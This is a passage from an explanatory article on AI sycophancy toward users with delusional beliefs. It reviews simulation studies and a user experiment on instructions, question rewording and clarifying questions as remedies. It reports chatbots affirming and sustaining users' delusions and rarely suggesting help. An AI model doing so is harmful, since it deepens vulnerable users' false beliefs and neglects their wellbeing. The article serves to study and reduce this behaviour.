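The easiest remedy is an instruction, such as the one De la Rosa and Madisetti tested in a simulation at Georgia Tech, reported in October 2026. The 73.8 percent drop in delusion-affirming replies that Lee describes is a relative reduction. If 50 of 100 replies affirmed the delusion without the instruction, about 13 would with it. The users were also simulated, so the result shows only that the models' replies changed, not that anyone's beliefs did.

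An earlier simulation suggests how models behave without such an instruction. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models, all since superseded, in 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, and another model scored their responses. The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91, which the researchers interpret as a strong tendency to keep the delusion going instead of challenging it. The models suggested safety measures, such as seeking help, in only 37 percent of the turns where the researchers looked for them.

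Instructions also work when users' beliefs are less extreme. Naveed and Fain's "objective" version of GPT-5.4 mini accepted users' assumptions less often, though people rated it lower.

An instruction to resist pressure can make a model resist evidence too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. If the man later reports that five of the seven older nights were bad, the assistant should become much more confident that the pattern is real. A model that has learned only to resist pressure might treat his report as more of it. A better instruction would be to ignore insistence but respond to evidence, and a fair test would measure whether the model does both.

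### Turning statements into questions

Users can also change how they word their ideas. Instead of announcing a discovery, the man could ask, "Do bad nights in these records come every nine nights more often than chance would produce?" Models resist a claim more when the user states it as a belief than when the user states it as fact. This suggests that asking a question would help, but it doesn't show how much more it would help than stating a belief.

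The question has to be about the doubtful part. "How can I track my rhythm better?" assumes the rhythm exists, and chatbots often accept such assumptions. A developer could have the assistant do the rewriting before it answers, so that users would benefit without knowing to do it themselves.

The assistant can also ask the user questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims. Asking "How many cycle lengths did you try before nine?" might help the man see the problem for himself.

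### Do clarifying questions make people more careful?

Asking users only about their preferences can make them less careful. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, for instance by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

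| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a reply with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the reply (0–100) | 61 | 68 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more of its replies, both correct and mistaken. They accepted correct replies more often than mistaken ones by 24 points, compared with 22 points for people who weren't asked questions, so the two groups were about equally good at telling the replies apart. Those who had answered questions also felt better understood and more satisfied. They accepted 60 percent of mistaken replies when the mistake was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the assistant had got the covered parts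 right because they had told it what they wanted.

The questions in this experiment were about preferences, and the answers had no bearing on whether a reply contained a mistake. Answers to questions about evidence, however, can change how likely an idea is to be true. If the man says he tried only nine-night cycles, the chance of finding his pattern by luck drops from about 44 percent to about 6 percent. If he says he works a nine-day shift rota, the rota is probably the cause. But he too may feel understood by the assistant and check its reply less closely, so the assistant should tell him what each answer changed: "Since you tried only one cycle length, luck is a less likely explanation than I thought, but your shifts could still explain the pattern."
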